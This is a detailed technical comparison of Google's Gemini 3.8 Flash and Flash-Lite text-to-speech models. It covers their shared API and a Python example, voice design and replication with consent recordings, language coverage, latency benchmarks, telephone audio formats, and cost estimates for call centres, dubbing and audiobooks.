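Google advertises Flash for its acting, regional dialects and stability over long scripts, but blind votes on short clips barely test these qualities, if at all. Voice Arena uses single sentences, and on Artificial Analysis' public voting page, *Speech Arena*, listeners need to hear only three seconds of each clip. A voice that gradually speeds up or changes character over an hour would not lose votes for it in either arena.

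Artificial Analysis also leaves strongly regional voices out of the Provider Voice Arena and uses only US and UK accents for English. The ratings therefore won't show whether Flash is much better than Flash-Lite at a rural Irish accent, for example.

Acting is harder to judge separately, because an ordinary arena vote doesn't show whether a model won by acting well or by reading a phone number clearly. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of seven speech models in ten Indian languages, addressed this by asking more than 1,900 native speakers for their overall preference and for separate judgements on six qualities, including expressiveness, liveliness and intelligibility.

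Arenas also don't measure how much a model's output varies from one take to the next. Artificial Analysis generates each clip once and uses it for all the votes. Producers care how many takes they need to get a good one, so Flash could be worth its price if it were more dependable than Flash-Lite, even if the best takes from both sounded the same.

Flash may therefore be clearly better at the work Google recommends it for, in ways the arenas don't test. The Hume AI results make this less likely. Flash leads Flash-Lite by only 0.04 on two-speaker dialogue, 0.02 on style tags and 0.07 on variation between turns, and these are all much closer to acting than a single neutral sentence is. Google DeepMind claims major improvements over 3.1 Flash TTS but gives no separate score for stability over long recordings, so that remains untested in public.

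A publisher can test this by generating a chapter of its own material on both models and asking listeners to compare passages from the beginning and the end without knowing which model made them. It would need about 150 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a preference as strong as the 61% in Japanese. For the same chance of detecting the 54% preference in English, it would need about 1,400 votes, and few publishers would want to pay for that many to find a difference most of their listeners wouldn't notice.

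## The shared interface and the features that differ

A publisher can run such a comparison with little programming because Flash and Flash-Lite accept the same requests. According to *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google's developer guide for both models, switching between them takes "a single parameter change", to the model's name. However, Flash covers more languages and is better at overlapping voices. Google's pages are inconsistent about whether Flash-Lite can design voices.

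### A request, part by part

The Python program below sends the same line of a story to both models.

```python
from google import genai
client = genai.Client()

def speak(model_name):
    return client.interactions.create(
        model=model_name,
        input=[{"type": "user_input", "content": [{
            "type": "text",
            "text": "The last train has gone. <sigh> We'll have to walk.",
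            "annotations": [{"type": "speech_metadata",
                             "style": "tired but amused"}],
        }]}],
        response_format={"type": "audio"},
        generation_config={"speech_config": [{"voice": "Sulafat"}]},
    )

flash = speak("gemini-3.8-flash-tts")
flash_lite = speak("gemini-3.8-flash-lite-tts")
```

The `speak` function builds the request. The last two lines run it with one model's name and then the other's, and nothing else changes.

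The second `text` entry holds the transcript, which the model reads word for word. If a developer writes "say this sadly" in front of the line, the voice may speak those words too.

Directions for delivery go in the `style` field. They can cover emotion, pace, pitch or volume, and they apply to a whole turn, meaning one stretch of text by one speaker. Google recommends trying each line without a style first, because most lines don't need one, and then adding a few words where the delivery is wrong. If the mood changes partway through a speech, the developer splits it into two turns and gives each its own style.

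Developers add a sound or pause at a particular word by putting a tag in angle brackets in the transcript, like the sigh in the example. Google recommends about 35 of these tags, including laughs, coughs, yawns, and short and long pauses. It advises developers to use only vocal sounds and to avoid effects such as applause. Capital letters put stress on a word, and ellipses and dashes produce smaller hesitations.

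"Sulafat", which Google describes as warm, is one of its 30 prebuilt voices. To use another voice, the developer replaces "Sulafat" with that voice's name or identifier.

The program receives a WAV file, an uncompressed audio format, with one channel and 24,000 samples a second. The audio takes up 48,000 bytes a second, or about 2.9 megabytes a minute. A program that streams the audio gets the same sound without the file header. Developers can also request mu-law or A-law, two encodings used in telephone systems. At the usual telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second, these take up a sixth of the space. Google doesn't list MP3 among the formats, so a podcast producer who needs it would have to convert the files.

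The interface is simple enough that Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, published a working tool on release day. Anyone with a Gemini API key can use the web page to write a conversation, give each speaker a voice and each line a style, and hear the result. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the code.

Developers who use the models through another company may get fewer features. The media-generation platform Scenario hosts both models and supports inline tags and two-speaker scenes on each. But according to Scenario's *Gemini TTS*, updated in October 2026, it offers only 30 voices and 24 combinations of language and region.

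### Four sources of voices

| Source | What the developer provides | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt voices | One of 30 names | Nothing to store |
| Voice library | An identifier from a searchable catalogue | Nothing to store |
| Voice design | A written description | Up to 200 voices per project, each kept for a year after its last use |
| Voice replication | A recording of the speaker and a recording of their consent | Counts toward the same 200, or a temporary key that lasts seven days |

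Google gives different sizes for the voice library: "hundreds" of additional voices in the developer guide, both "over a thousand" and "thousands" on a single Google DeepMind page, and more than 2,000 in the announcement. The announcement's figure is the best supported, since Willison's tool loaded 2,089 voices from the catalogue on release day. Google's previous speech models had 30 voices (Loupia, 2026, *Gemini 3.8*).

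Developers can search the catalogue by language, region, accent, gender, pitch, character type and intended use, such as audiobooks or news. Constantin notes that the catalogue includes regional varieties such as Quebec French and Scots English. A company that needs a calm Scottish narrator may find one without designing or copying a voice, and it won't have to store anything.

To design a voice, the developer sends a description and gets back an identifier and a short sample recording. Age, gender and accent belong in the description, and Google warns against trying to change them later through the `style` field. Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* that in November Google was also preparing a similar feature for Gemini app users.

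### How long custom voices last

The limit of 200 applies to designed and replicated voices together. A developer who wants designed voices for 250 game characters would need to split them across two projects or use library voices for the minor parts.

Google deletes a saved voice after a year without use. Generating speech in the voice or using it as the base for a remix restarts the year. An author who publishes a sequel 18 months after the last book could therefore lose the narrator's voice. Generating a one-second line every few months prevents this and costs a small fraction of a cent, now and after the January price increase.

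Losing a designed voice matters more than losing a replicated one, because the same written description will probably produce a somewhat different voice the second time. A developer who still has the original recordings can replicate a speaker again.

Developers can choose not to have Google store a replicated voice. The API then returns a key, which the developer's program keeps and sends with each request. The key expires after seven days. This suits a service that copies many customers' voices for short jobs, because the keys don't use any of the 200 places. It's a poor fit for a long project, which would presumably need a new key every week.

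### Using one saved voice on both models

A saved voice should work on both models, because they use the same request format and Google's feature table lists both as supporting designed and replicated voices. The saved voice's identifier goes in the same field as a prebuilt voice's name.

Google doesn't promise that the voice will sound the same on both models. It says the 3.8 models are trained to prioritise the voice's reference audio over written directions, which suggests that both will produce a recognisably similar speaker. Pace, intonation and acting could still differ, since these depend on the model as well as the voice. The same applies to prebuilt voices, so "Sulafat" may not sound quite the same on Flash and Flash-Lite.

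This matters to a company that wants the same brand voice in its advertisements, made with Flash, and on its phone line, which uses Flash-Lite. Before committing to a voice, the company should generate the same dozen lines on both models and compare the recordings. If it designs the voice itself, it shouldn't rely on the sample recording alone, because that may come from only one of the models.

### Whether Flash-Lite can design voices

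A footnote on Google DeepMind's product page limits voice design to Flash, but the table in the developer guide lists it for both models. Most other evidence suggests that only Flash has it. Constantin, reporting Google's announcement, describes voice design as a Flash feature, and Google's published Hume AI scores for voice design include Flash but not Flash-Lite.

The footnote and the table could both be right if one refers to creating a voice and the other to using it. Voice design may require Flash, while Flash-Lite customers can still use the finished voice in any number of requests. This is the most likely explanation, because Google tells developers to design the character first and then use its identifier in their speech requests. But Google hasn't confirmed it, and the table could be wrong.

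The disagreement should make little practical difference. A developer can design a voice in AI Studio and try it on Flash-Lite for less than a cent. A company that plans to create thousands of voices automatically has more reason to ask Google which model creates them and what that costs.

Flash-Lite's support for voice replication is less doubtful. Constantin also attributes this feature to Flash, but Google recommends Flash-Lite for "reliable voice replication", so Flash-Lite must at least be able to speak in a copied voice.

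### Scenes with two speakers

Both models can generate a two-speaker scene from a single request. The developer assigns a voice to each speaker, then labels every turn with the speaker's name and, if needed, a style.

Both voices in a two-speaker conversation must be prebuilt. Voices from the larger library probably qualify, because Google labels them "prebuilt" in the catalogue, but designed and replicated voices don't. To use custom voices in a conversation, or to include three or more speakers, a developer has to generate each turn separately and join the recordings.

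Generating turns separately also means giving up Google's method for overlapping speech. In a two-speaker request, the writer can put one person's reaction inside the other's line, between vertical bars:

`We open on Monday |already?| if the permit comes through.`

The listener then says "already?" without waiting for a turn. With several such insertions, two people can count down together or talk over each other for a whole sentence. Google says this kind of extended overlap "works best" on Flash, which implies that Flash-Lite will attempt it but produce less reliable results. Google doesn't distinguish between the models for brief reactions like "already?". The models have nearly equal Hume AI scores for dialogue, but Google doesn't say whether the test scripts included any overlap, so the scores don't show whether Flash handles it better.

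Google also recommends Flash for scripts with many tags for laughs, sighs and similar sounds. Both models accept the same tags, so Google is claiming that Flash performs them better, which a producer can check by running a page of script through both.

### Languages

Language coverage is the clearest difference between the models, and it decides which one some customers choose. Google says Flash supports over 130 languages and Flash-Lite over 100. Its table has 132 entries for Flash and 103 for Flash-Lite, but lists five languages twice, once for each script. Flash supports every language that Flash-Lite does.

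The 29 entries that only Flash supports include some widely spoken languages:

- in Europe, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian, Slovenian, Albanian and Luxembourgish
- in Asia, Thai, Burmese, Sindhi, Tajik and Uyghur
- in Africa, Swahili, Somali, Igbo, Tigrinya and Southern Sotho

The language table lists 23 of the European Union's 24 official languages for Flash and 19 for Flash-Lite. Irish is missing from both, as are Ukrainian, Urdu and Zulu. The last three omissions are surprising because the table includes Latgalian and Occitan. The table may be incomplete, so a developer who needs one of the missing languages should test it before promising it to customers.

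Support can depend on the script as well as the language. Flash-Lite supports Minangkabau, a language spoken in Indonesia, when the text is in Arabic script but not when it is in Latin script.

Because both models accept identical requests, a company's program can use Flash for Swedish and Thai and Flash-Lite for everything else, so the company pays the higher price only for the languages that need it. The program has to choose the model for each request, because the models detect the language of the text automatically but can't pass a request to each other.

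A tick in the table does not indicate quality. The Voice Arena ratings cover only languages that both models support, so there is little public evidence about how well Flash speaks the others.

### Copying a real person's voice

Voice replication needs a 30-second sample of the speaker and a second recording of the same person giving consent. Google's system compares the two recordings and creates the voice only if they match, according to Constantin.

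Requiring a consent recording stops the simplest kind of abuse, copying someone's voice from a podcast or film without asking. It protects less against someone who fakes the recording with another cloning tool. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the open-model host Hugging Face, proposes a way to make such fakes harder. The speaker reads a newly generated sentence of about 20 words that names the cloning model, and the system accepts it only from a live microphone, not as an uploaded file. Google's API receives the consent recording as audio from the developer's program, so Google presumably can't tell whether the person spoke it live.

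The rule also excludes some legitimate uses. A publisher might own the rights to a dead narrator's recordings, but the narrator can't record a consent statement.

Google left Europe out of voice replication at launch, Loupia reported on the French technology site Clubic. The exclusion may still apply, because replication stayed in preview when the models were later released in Google Cloud's EU region. European companies should check Google's current terms, including whether they can use a voice that a partner replicated outside Europe. The exclusion concerns replication, so it shouldn't affect designed voices or the library.

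### Watermarks

Constantin reports that both models put a SynthID watermark in every clip, and that replicated voices also carry C2PA content credentials. SynthID is Google's system for adding a pattern to the sound that software can detect but listeners aren't supposed to notice. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin.

C2PA credentials are easier to lose than the SynthID watermark. They are extra data attached to the file, so converting the file or copying only its sound can remove them, and headerless audio has no obvious place for them. A developer who joins separate turns by two replicated voices will probably lose the credentials, because Google's instructions for joining turns involve headerless audio or removing the file headers. The watermark should survive because it is part of the sound. A company that has to label synthetic speech for its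 audience shouldn't rely on either mark, because ordinary listeners can't hear the watermark and many won't inspect a file's credentials.

### Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS

Changing the model's name is enough to switch between Flash and Flash-Lite, but not to upgrade from 3.1 Flash TTS. With the new models, directions go in a different place and the output is a different kind of file.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Both 3.8 models |
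|---|---|---|
| Direction for a whole line | Inside the text | In the `style` field |
| Laughs, sighs and pauses | Tags in square brackets | Tags in angle brackets |
| Speaker's name | Inside the text | In a separate field on every turn |
| Character description | Long notes sent with the script | A designed or library voice |
| Default audio when not streaming | Raw sound without a header | WAV file |

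The directions need the most work. The old example in Google's *テキスト読み上げ生成(TTS)*, the Japanese edition of the guide, starts the text sent to the model with "Say cheerfully:". A 3.8 model treats those words as part of the script and may read them aloud. The program won't report an error, so somebody has to listen to the results.

Davaajav, a product marketing manager at Google Cloud, promoted more than 200 tags for 3.1 Flash TTS, many of which expressed emotions. In the 3.8 models, emotions belong in the `style` field, and only brief sounds and pauses stay in the text. A paragraph that changes mood several times must therefore be split into several turns, which is tedious to do by hand for a large archive.

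The change of file format is easier to fix but easy to miss. Programs written for 3.1 often add a WAV header to the raw audio. If they do the same to a 3.8 file, which already has a header, the player treats the second one as sound. That header is only 44 bytes, so it would play for less than a thousandth of a second, perhaps as a faint click at the start of every clip. The developer can delete the step that adds the header or ask the API for raw audio as before.

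Developers also need Google's programming library, version 2.25.0 or later for Python or 2.24.0 or later for JavaScript. They may not have to rewrite their programs to use the newer type of call in the example above, since Google also gives audio settings for the older one, `generateContent`.

Replacing long character notes with a saved voice might fix a known problem with 3.1 Flash TTS. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the speaker's identity changed between requests and called this the main obstacle to using the model in a product. The developer used the model through an intermediary service, which may have contributed to the problem. Google says long notes are the most common cause of such drift, and that telling the model to keep the voice steady makes the drift worse. It advises developers to choose or design the voice once,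 send its identifier with every request, and leave the `style` field short or empty.

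## Speed and live voice agents

A voice agent sends a new request for every reply, and the caller hears nothing until the audio starts to arrive. People are used to very short waits in conversation. Gradium (2026), a company that sells speech models, cites research in ten languages that found an average gap of 208 milliseconds (ms), about a fifth of a second, between one speaker and the next. If an agent takes two seconds to answer, the caller may assume it didn't hear and start talking again just as the reply begins.

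Google recommends Flash-Lite for voice agents, and Google DeepMind calls its speech models "impressively fast". Neither the product page nor the developer guide gives a response time for Flash or Flash-Lite.

### Where the delay comes from

In a cascade, transcribing the caller, writing the reply and speaking it each add delay. The recognition step has to detect when the caller has finished, and if it does this too early, it cuts off someone who has paused in the middle of a card number. The language model takes a moment to start writing, and longer if it has to look up an order first. The TTS model then needs time to produce sound.

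Streaming shortens the wait because each step can start before the previous one has finished. The invented figures below show how much this can matter for a 60-word reply, which takes 24 seconds to speak. In this example, the language model starts after 400 ms and writes 50 words a second, and the TTS model generates speech ten times faster than it plays.

| Step | Without streaming | With streaming |
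|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of the question and transcribe it | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Write the reply | 1,600 ms for all 60 words | 600 ms for the first 10 words |
| Turn it into speech | 2,400 ms for the whole recording | 200 ms for the first sound |
| Caller's total wait | 4,300 ms | 1,100 ms |

The first ten words take four seconds to say. The language model needs only one more second to write the other 50, so the caller never notices that delay. In this example, a TTS model that started speaking in half the time would cut the wait only from 1,100 to 1,000 ms. A developer with a slow agent should time every step before assuming the TTS model is the cause.

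Streaming doesn't remove the delay when a voice agent has to finish a slow database lookup before it can start its answer. The usual remedy is to play a stored phrase, such as "Let me check that for you", during the lookup.

### Time to first audio and throughput

Time to first audio determines how long a caller waits. Throughput, the amount of text a model converts per second, determines how long a publisher waits for a finished recording. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

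To measure throughput, Artificial Analysis sends each model about 500 characters of text, divides the character count by the time until the whole clip has arrived, and reports the median over three days. In late November, the fastest model in its comparison was Amazon's Polly Neural, at 1,148 characters a second. At that rate, a 500-character reply is ready in under half a second, although it takes about 36 seconds to play.

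A phone call needs far less throughput. At 150 words a minute, a voice speaks about 14 characters a second, so a model that generates sound at twice that speed can keep ahead of what the caller hears. The sound would break up below 14 characters a second, but throughput far above that makes no difference to the caller, provided the sound is streamed.

Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio from when it submits the complete text to when a listener would first hear speech. If the first piece of audio arrives after 100 ms but opens with 250 ms of silence, the result is 350 ms. Speech counts as audible from the first 10 ms stretch louder than a fixed threshold of 1% of the maximum amplitude.

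The company tests each model once a day, at a random time and with a random English voice. After an uncounted warm-up request, it sends 12 texts of 20 to 700 characters, and it publishes the seven-day average. If a model can't stream, the company measures the time until the whole recording arrives. The test doesn't detect interruptions later in the audio, and because it starts from a finished text, it excludes the time a language model would take to write one.

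Counting the silence can more than double a model's measured response time. Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026) reports that Gradium's time rose overnight from 171.9 to 429.6 ms when the testing company Coval began including the silence on 3 June 2026, though Gradium's model hadn't changed. Gradium then trained a new model that starts speaking at once, cutting its time to 214 ms. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 had the second-fastest response on Coval's board in September, at 151 ms, but callers would have waited through another 134 ms of silence.

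Many advertised latency figures exclude the silence at the start of a clip. NVIDIA's *What text-to-speech models have the lowest time-to-first-byte latency* (2026) gives 78 ms for the company's Magpie model, but that is the time until the first playable audio arrives, on a processor handling a single request. Speech could take much longer to start on a busy service whose clips begin with silence.

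### Figures for rival models

Coval's results from 8 September 2026 give some idea of what Flash and Flash-Lite have to compete with. Coval used 480 English samples per model, and its timings include opening silence. The word error rate is the share of words that speech recognition software got wrong when transcribing the generated speech.

| Model | Median time to first audio | 95% of requests start within | Word error rate |
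|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxions vui | 51 ms | 96 ms | 5.3% |
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 ms | 111 ms | 5.3% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 ms | 225 ms | 6.5% |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 290 ms | 522 ms | 5.0% |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 ms | 393 ms | 4.3% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 ms | 696 ms | 5.3% |

Gradium published this selection and competes with every company in it, but Coval's testing code is public and its board is live, so anyone can check the numbers. Gradium recommends that a voice agent allow 200 to 300 ms for text-to-speech. Sonic 3.6, which Voice Arena listeners rated about level with Flash in English, exceeds that. ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 is well within it but had the highest error rate of the 14 models Gradium listed. Small differences in error rate mean little, since Gradium's own rate moved between 4.8% and 6.2% within a week.

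The 95% figure in the third column matters as much as the median. If delays are independent, a call with ten replies has a 40% chance of including at least one slower than that figure. With Aura-2, about four calls in ten would include a reply that the TTS step alone delayed by more than half a second.

Coval also leaves out the time needed to open a connection, which is typically 50 to 200 ms. Opening a new connection for each reply adds this delay to every reply, so an agent should keep one connection open for the whole call.

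The Coval results predate the two Gemini models by two weeks, and Gradium's selection has no older Gemini model either. Developers can look for a current Gemini figure in Artificial Analysis's chart of time to first audio, which covers the previous seven days. In late November, the chart had data for 25 of the 29 models selected on the site's board.

Flash-Lite may not start speaking sooner than Flash, despite its name and lower price, because the delay also depends on how busy Google's servers are and how much silence the model generates before the first word.

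A developer can measure the difference by streaming the same hundred replies from both models, timing how long the first audio takes to arrive, and adding the length of any silence at its start. If each reply lasts ten seconds, the test costs about 38 cents until 31 December and about 75 cents from January. It should run from the server that will host the agent, at the hours when customers call.

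### Google's advice for voice agents

Google tells developers to make one TTS request per turn, as text arrives from the language model. In Google's examples, each request contains its complete text, so the developer's program has to collect the language model's output until there is enough to speak, usually a sentence, before sending it. Google also advises splitting long replies into shorter turns.

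Very short pieces may make the intonation jump, because the model generates each one without access to the audio of the previous one. Whole sentences are a sensible compromise, perhaps with a short one first so the audio starts sooner.

Shorter turns also waste less money when callers interrupt. The model generates audio faster than it plays, so a 30-second reply may be complete, and billed, before the caller breaks in after five seconds. If the program sends one sentence at a time and stays only slightly ahead of what the caller has heard, it can cancel the rest.

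Google's usual advice to pick one voice and keep the `style` field short or empty applies to agents too. Any style should be one short phrase, such as "casual, friendly", used for the whole conversation. A bank's agent that sounded cheerful in one sentence and grave in the next would be unsettling, even if each style suited its sentence.

The TTS model reads its text word for word, so the language model has to write text that makes sense when spoken. Bullet points, web links and stage directions that look fine in a chat window can sound like nonsense on the phone. Google suggests including natural hesitations, such as "oh, uh, yeah", to make speech sound more human, though these may suit a companion app better than a pharmacy phone line.

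### Sound for telephone lines

The models can produce two telephone formats, mu-law and A-law, which are both versions of the G.711 standard. Google lists mu-law as common in North America and Japan, and A-law as common in Europe and most other places.

Each format stores a sample of sound in 8 bits, which allows only 256 levels. Evenly spaced levels would make quiet speech very rough, so both formats place the levels closer together for quiet sounds and further apart for loud ones. In mu-law, a sound with amplitude x, where 1 is the loudest possible, goes to this position on the scale:

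ln(1 + 255x) ÷ ln(256)

A quiet sound at 1% of the maximum lands 23% of the way up the scale. With 128 levels on each side of zero, about 29 levels cover the range from silence to that sound, compared with about one if the levels were evenly spaced.

The developer should also set the sample rate to 8,000 samples a second. The models normally output 24,000, and if a phone system played that audio at 8,000, callers would hear the voice deepened and slowed to a third of its proper speed.

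Audio at 8,000 samples a second can't contain frequencies above 4,000 hertz, while the models' normal output can go up to 12,000. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" is in the missing range, which is why people spell out names on the phone. An agent using either model should do the same when reading a booking reference ("S for sugar"). The phone line also removes some of the acoustic detail that Google advertises in Flash, so a company choosing a model for calls should compare the 8,000-sample versions, where the cheaper model may sound just as good.

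### When a Live model is the better choice

Google's Live models take in speech and reply in speech, which avoids handovers between separate models. Google recommends them for interactive, unstructured conversation, and TTS for reciting an exact text. Blake (2026) notes in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* that Gemini 3.8 Live keeps track of the conversation when a user interrupts. In a cascade of separate models, the developer has to stop the sound and work out how much of the reply the caller heard.

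Users seem to prefer quicker responses. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants held live conversations with two unnamed systems and chose the one they preferred. Systems that responded sooner generally got higher ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal thinking setting, came first with a rating of 1,046 and took 0.96 seconds to produce its first audio. A cascade from ElevenLabs scored 937, which means people would be expected to choose the Gemini model over it about 65% of the time.

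But the Gemini model completed only 74.6% of the tasks that required an action, such as placing a takeaway order, while the cascade completed 90.5%. Some failed conversations sounded successful, which is worse for a business than an obvious failure because the customer hangs up believing the order was placed.

SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the best completion rate, at 94.7%, so this isn't a general weakness of models that work directly in speech. Google has also replaced the model it had in that test. Blake reports that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking led Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index in September with 82.6, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra at 81.5. Blake puts the new Live models' response cycle at under 500 ms, though that may not measure the same thing as the 0.96 seconds.

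A Live model is therefore a good first choice for a language tutor or a companion app, where conversation is the main purpose and users interrupt freely. A cascade suits a bank that must read out a legal notice word for word, or an insurer that wants software to check each answer before the customer hears it.

### What 100,000 calls cost

Suppose a call centre handles 100,000 calls a month and the agent speaks for two minutes in each. That is 200,000 minutes of speech, which at the standard per-minute prices comes to:

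| Model | Monthly cost until 31 December 2026 | Monthly cost from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Flash-Lite | $1,800 | $3,600 |

The text adds about $17.50 a month on either model until 31 December, and $35 from January. Speech recognition, the language model and the phone line cost extra. Live calls can't use the batch discount because batch results come back too late.

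Flash-Lite saves $900 a month this year and $1,800 a month, or 1.8 cents per call, from January 2027, for a total of $21,600 that year. Flash would pay for itself if its voice kept even a few hundred calls a month from going to a human agent at several dollars each, but no published test shows that it does.

The call centre can save money on either model by storing the audio of anything the agent says in every call. If 20 seconds of each call is the same greeting and privacy notice, generating it once avoids about 33,000 minutes of generated speech a month. From January, that saves $900 a month on Flash or $600 on Flash-Lite. The greeting also plays without waiting for a model.

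A Live model costs $3,600 a month for the same amount of speech in both periods, plus the charge for processing the caller's audio. From January, Flash-Lite costs the same for speech, but the Live model also replaces the other two models in the cascade, so its total cost may well be lower.

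## Audiobooks, dubbing and other recorded audio

Response time matters much less for recorded audio than for a voice agent, because no listener is waiting while the audio is generated. Producers can discard bad takes, and if they can wait for results, they can use Google's 50% batch discount. The discount applies to both models in the Gemini API, before and after the January price increase.

### How Google divides the work

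Google recommends Flash for complex dialogue, scripts full of laughs and sighs, difficult pronunciations, minority dialects and long narration. It recommends Flash-Lite for bulk production, read-aloud features and everyday speech by one speaker in a major language. According to Constantin, Google also intends Flash for games and audiobooks, and Flash-Lite for dubbing.

Podcasts are on both of Google's lists, which makes sense because they vary in how much acting they need. A news summary read by one voice needs little, while two hosts who joke and talk over each other need a lot. A plain history book is just as hard to place because it is both a long narration and everyday speech by one speaker.

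The price difference is too small to matter for many jobs. The examples below use standard prices and a reading speed of 150 words a minute.

| Job | Flash, until 31 December 2026 | Flash-Lite, until 31 December 2026 | Flash, from 1 January 2027 | Flash-Lite, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbing a film with 45 minutes of speech into one language | $0.61 | $0.41 | $1.22 | $0.81 |
| 20,000 game lines of four seconds each | $18 | $12 | $36 | $24 |
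| A month of read-aloud news, at 200 articles of 800 words a day | $432 | $288 | $864 | $576 |

A game studio has no financial reason to avoid Flash. The news site would save nearly $3,500 in 2027 by using Flash-Lite. The site can generate the audio for each article once and play the same file to every reader, so its bill doesn't grow with its audience. An app that reads people's own documents aloud has to generate nearly all its audio separately for each user, so it benefits most from Flash-Lite's lower price.

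In dubbing, a translated line also has to fit the time the actor spends speaking, but both models accept only text, so they can't use the film's timing. Google's guide explains how to speed up a turn or add a pause, but not how to set its length in seconds. The studio has to generate a line, measure it and, if it runs too long, shorten the translation or ask for a faster reading. Even at three takes per line, generating the film's speech costs only $1.22 per language on Flash-Lite until 31 December.

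A studio that wants to keep the original actor's voice needs voice replication and the actor's consent. Keverenge reports that Google blocks replication in AI Studio in places including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois.

For live events, Google sells a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which turns speech in one language into speech in another as the person talks. It costs about 3.7 cents a minute, which is four times Flash-Lite's price until 31 December and twice from January, but includes recognising and translating the speech. For a film, it is safer to do the recognition, translation and speech generation as separate steps, because a translator can correct the script before anyone hears it.

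### Google's own products

Google uses Flash in its research assistant, Gemini Notebook, and Flash-Lite in its video editor, Google Vids, according to Keverenge. Vids uses text-to-speech for voiceovers. The April version ran on 3.1 Flash TTS and offered 30 voices in 24 languages, according to Google Workspace's *New more expressive AI voiceovers in Google Vids, and 16 additional languages* (2026). Users could add an instruction such as "Read this like you're excited".

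Google therefore considers Flash-Lite good enough to narrate workplace videos. That is only modest evidence of quality, because Google pays for the computing in its own products, which gives it a reason to pick the cheaper model.

### Recordings longer than 40 minutes

Both models can keep a voice consistent for hours, according to Keverenge, but neither can generate an hour of speech in one request. A request can hold about 5,500 English words and return about 43 minutes of audio, so a ten-hour audiobook of about 90,000 words needs at least 17 requests.

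The reading speed determines which limit applies first. At 120 words a minute, 5,500 words take 46 minutes, which exceeds the output limit. Below about 130 words a minute, the recording would presumably stop before the text ends. A publisher of slow, meditative books should send less text at a time and check that each recording includes the last sentence.

One chapter per request is a sensible starting point. Listeners expect a pause between chapters, which helps to hide small changes in the voice. In a ten-hour book with 25 chapters, each request would produce an average of 24 minutes of audio.

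Shorter requests make corrections easier. Suppose the model mispronounces a name once in a 24-minute chapter. Generating the chapter again on Flash costs 32 cents until 31 December and 65 cents from January, but the new take will differ throughout, so somebody has to listen to all 24 minutes again. If the publisher generated the chapter one paragraph at a time, it can replace just the paragraph with the mistake. But shorter requests also create more joins, and the pace or tone can jump at each one.

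### Voice drift

Voice drift is an unwanted change in how a speaker sounds, within a recording or from one request to the next. The voice might start to sound younger, lose its accent or sound as if it was recorded in a different room. Drift is a bigger problem in audiobooks than in most other recordings, because people listen to the same narrator for hours and may hear chapters 1 and 20 on the same day.

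Google says long written directions are the main cause of drift. They probably cause it by giving the model a second description of the speaker, alongside the voice's reference audio. If a long note about a weathered sailor in his sixties doesn't match the audio, the model may resolve the mismatch differently each time.

Google warns against using the `style` field to change a speaker's age or gender, so a single voice can't read a novel the way many narrators do, sounding old for an old man and young for a child. Each of those characters needs a separate voice. The `style` field still works for temporary changes such as whispering, muttering or being out of breath.

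Google suggests describing a recurring delivery with exactly the same short phrase each time. A publisher could keep a list of approved phrases for each character, so that "muttering" in chapter 3 doesn't become "speaking under his breath, barely audible" in chapter 12.

Google recommends Flash for long narration that needs a steady voice and "room tone", the faint background sound of the place where a recording seems to be made. A publisher can check whether both stay steady by playing the first minute of chapters 1, 10 and 20 in a row. Authors whose manuscripts aren't confidential can run a small test on the Gemini API's free tier, which covers both models.

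Dividing a book into turns takes more work than choosing the voices. In Davaajav's audiobook example for 3.1 Flash TTS, an explorer goes from caution to panic, with six emotions in six short sentences. The same passage requires six separate turns with the 3.8 models. Davaajav considers manual tagging inefficient for long texts and suggests having a text model add the tags.

The same approach should work for the new models. A ten-hour book is about 130,000 text tokens, and a copy with speakers and styles marked might be 160,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google text model priced separately from the speech models, could read the book and write the marked copy for about 44 cents. It will sometimes give a line to the wrong character, so an editor should check at least the scenes with many characters.

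### An audiobook made with both models

A publisher can use Flash-Lite for the narrator and Flash for the characters. The publisher's program sends each turn to the right model, asks for raw audio without file headers, and joins the pieces in order with suitable pauses.

Suppose a ten-hour novel is 80% narration and 20% dialogue. Ten hours of speech is 900,000 audio tokens. Until 31 December, the 720,000 tokens of narration cost $4.32 on Flash-Lite and the 180,000 tokens of dialogue cost $1.62 on Flash, for a total of $5.94.

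| Ten-hour audiobook | Standard, until 31 December 2026 | Batch, until 31 December 2026 | Standard, from 1 January 2027 | Batch, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash only | $8.10 | $4.05 | $16.20 | $8.10 |
| Flash-Lite for narration, Flash for dialogue | $5.94 | $2.97 | $11.88 | $5.94 |
| Flash-Lite only | $5.40 | $2.70 | $10.80 | $5.40 |

These figures leave out the text, which adds about six cents at the standard rate until 31 December.

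At standard prices, using both models instead of Flash alone saves $2.16 this year and $4.32 from January. If an editor earns $30 an hour, $2.16 pays for about four minutes of work. Batch processing saves more with less trouble. Until 31 December, a publisher who can wait for the results can produce the whole book with Flash for $4.05, which is less than the mixed version costs at standard prices.

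The amount of extra editing the mixed version needs depends on the kind of audiobook. If each character has a custom voice, the publisher has to generate every turn separately anyway, and choosing a model for each turn takes a line or two of code. If one narrator reads the whole book, the publisher would have to separate out the dialogue just to save two dollars. At five seconds a line, two hours of dialogue is 1,440 lines. With narration between most of them, the program would have to join nearly 2,900 recordings, and a badly timed pause at 1% of the joins would leave about 29 places to fix.

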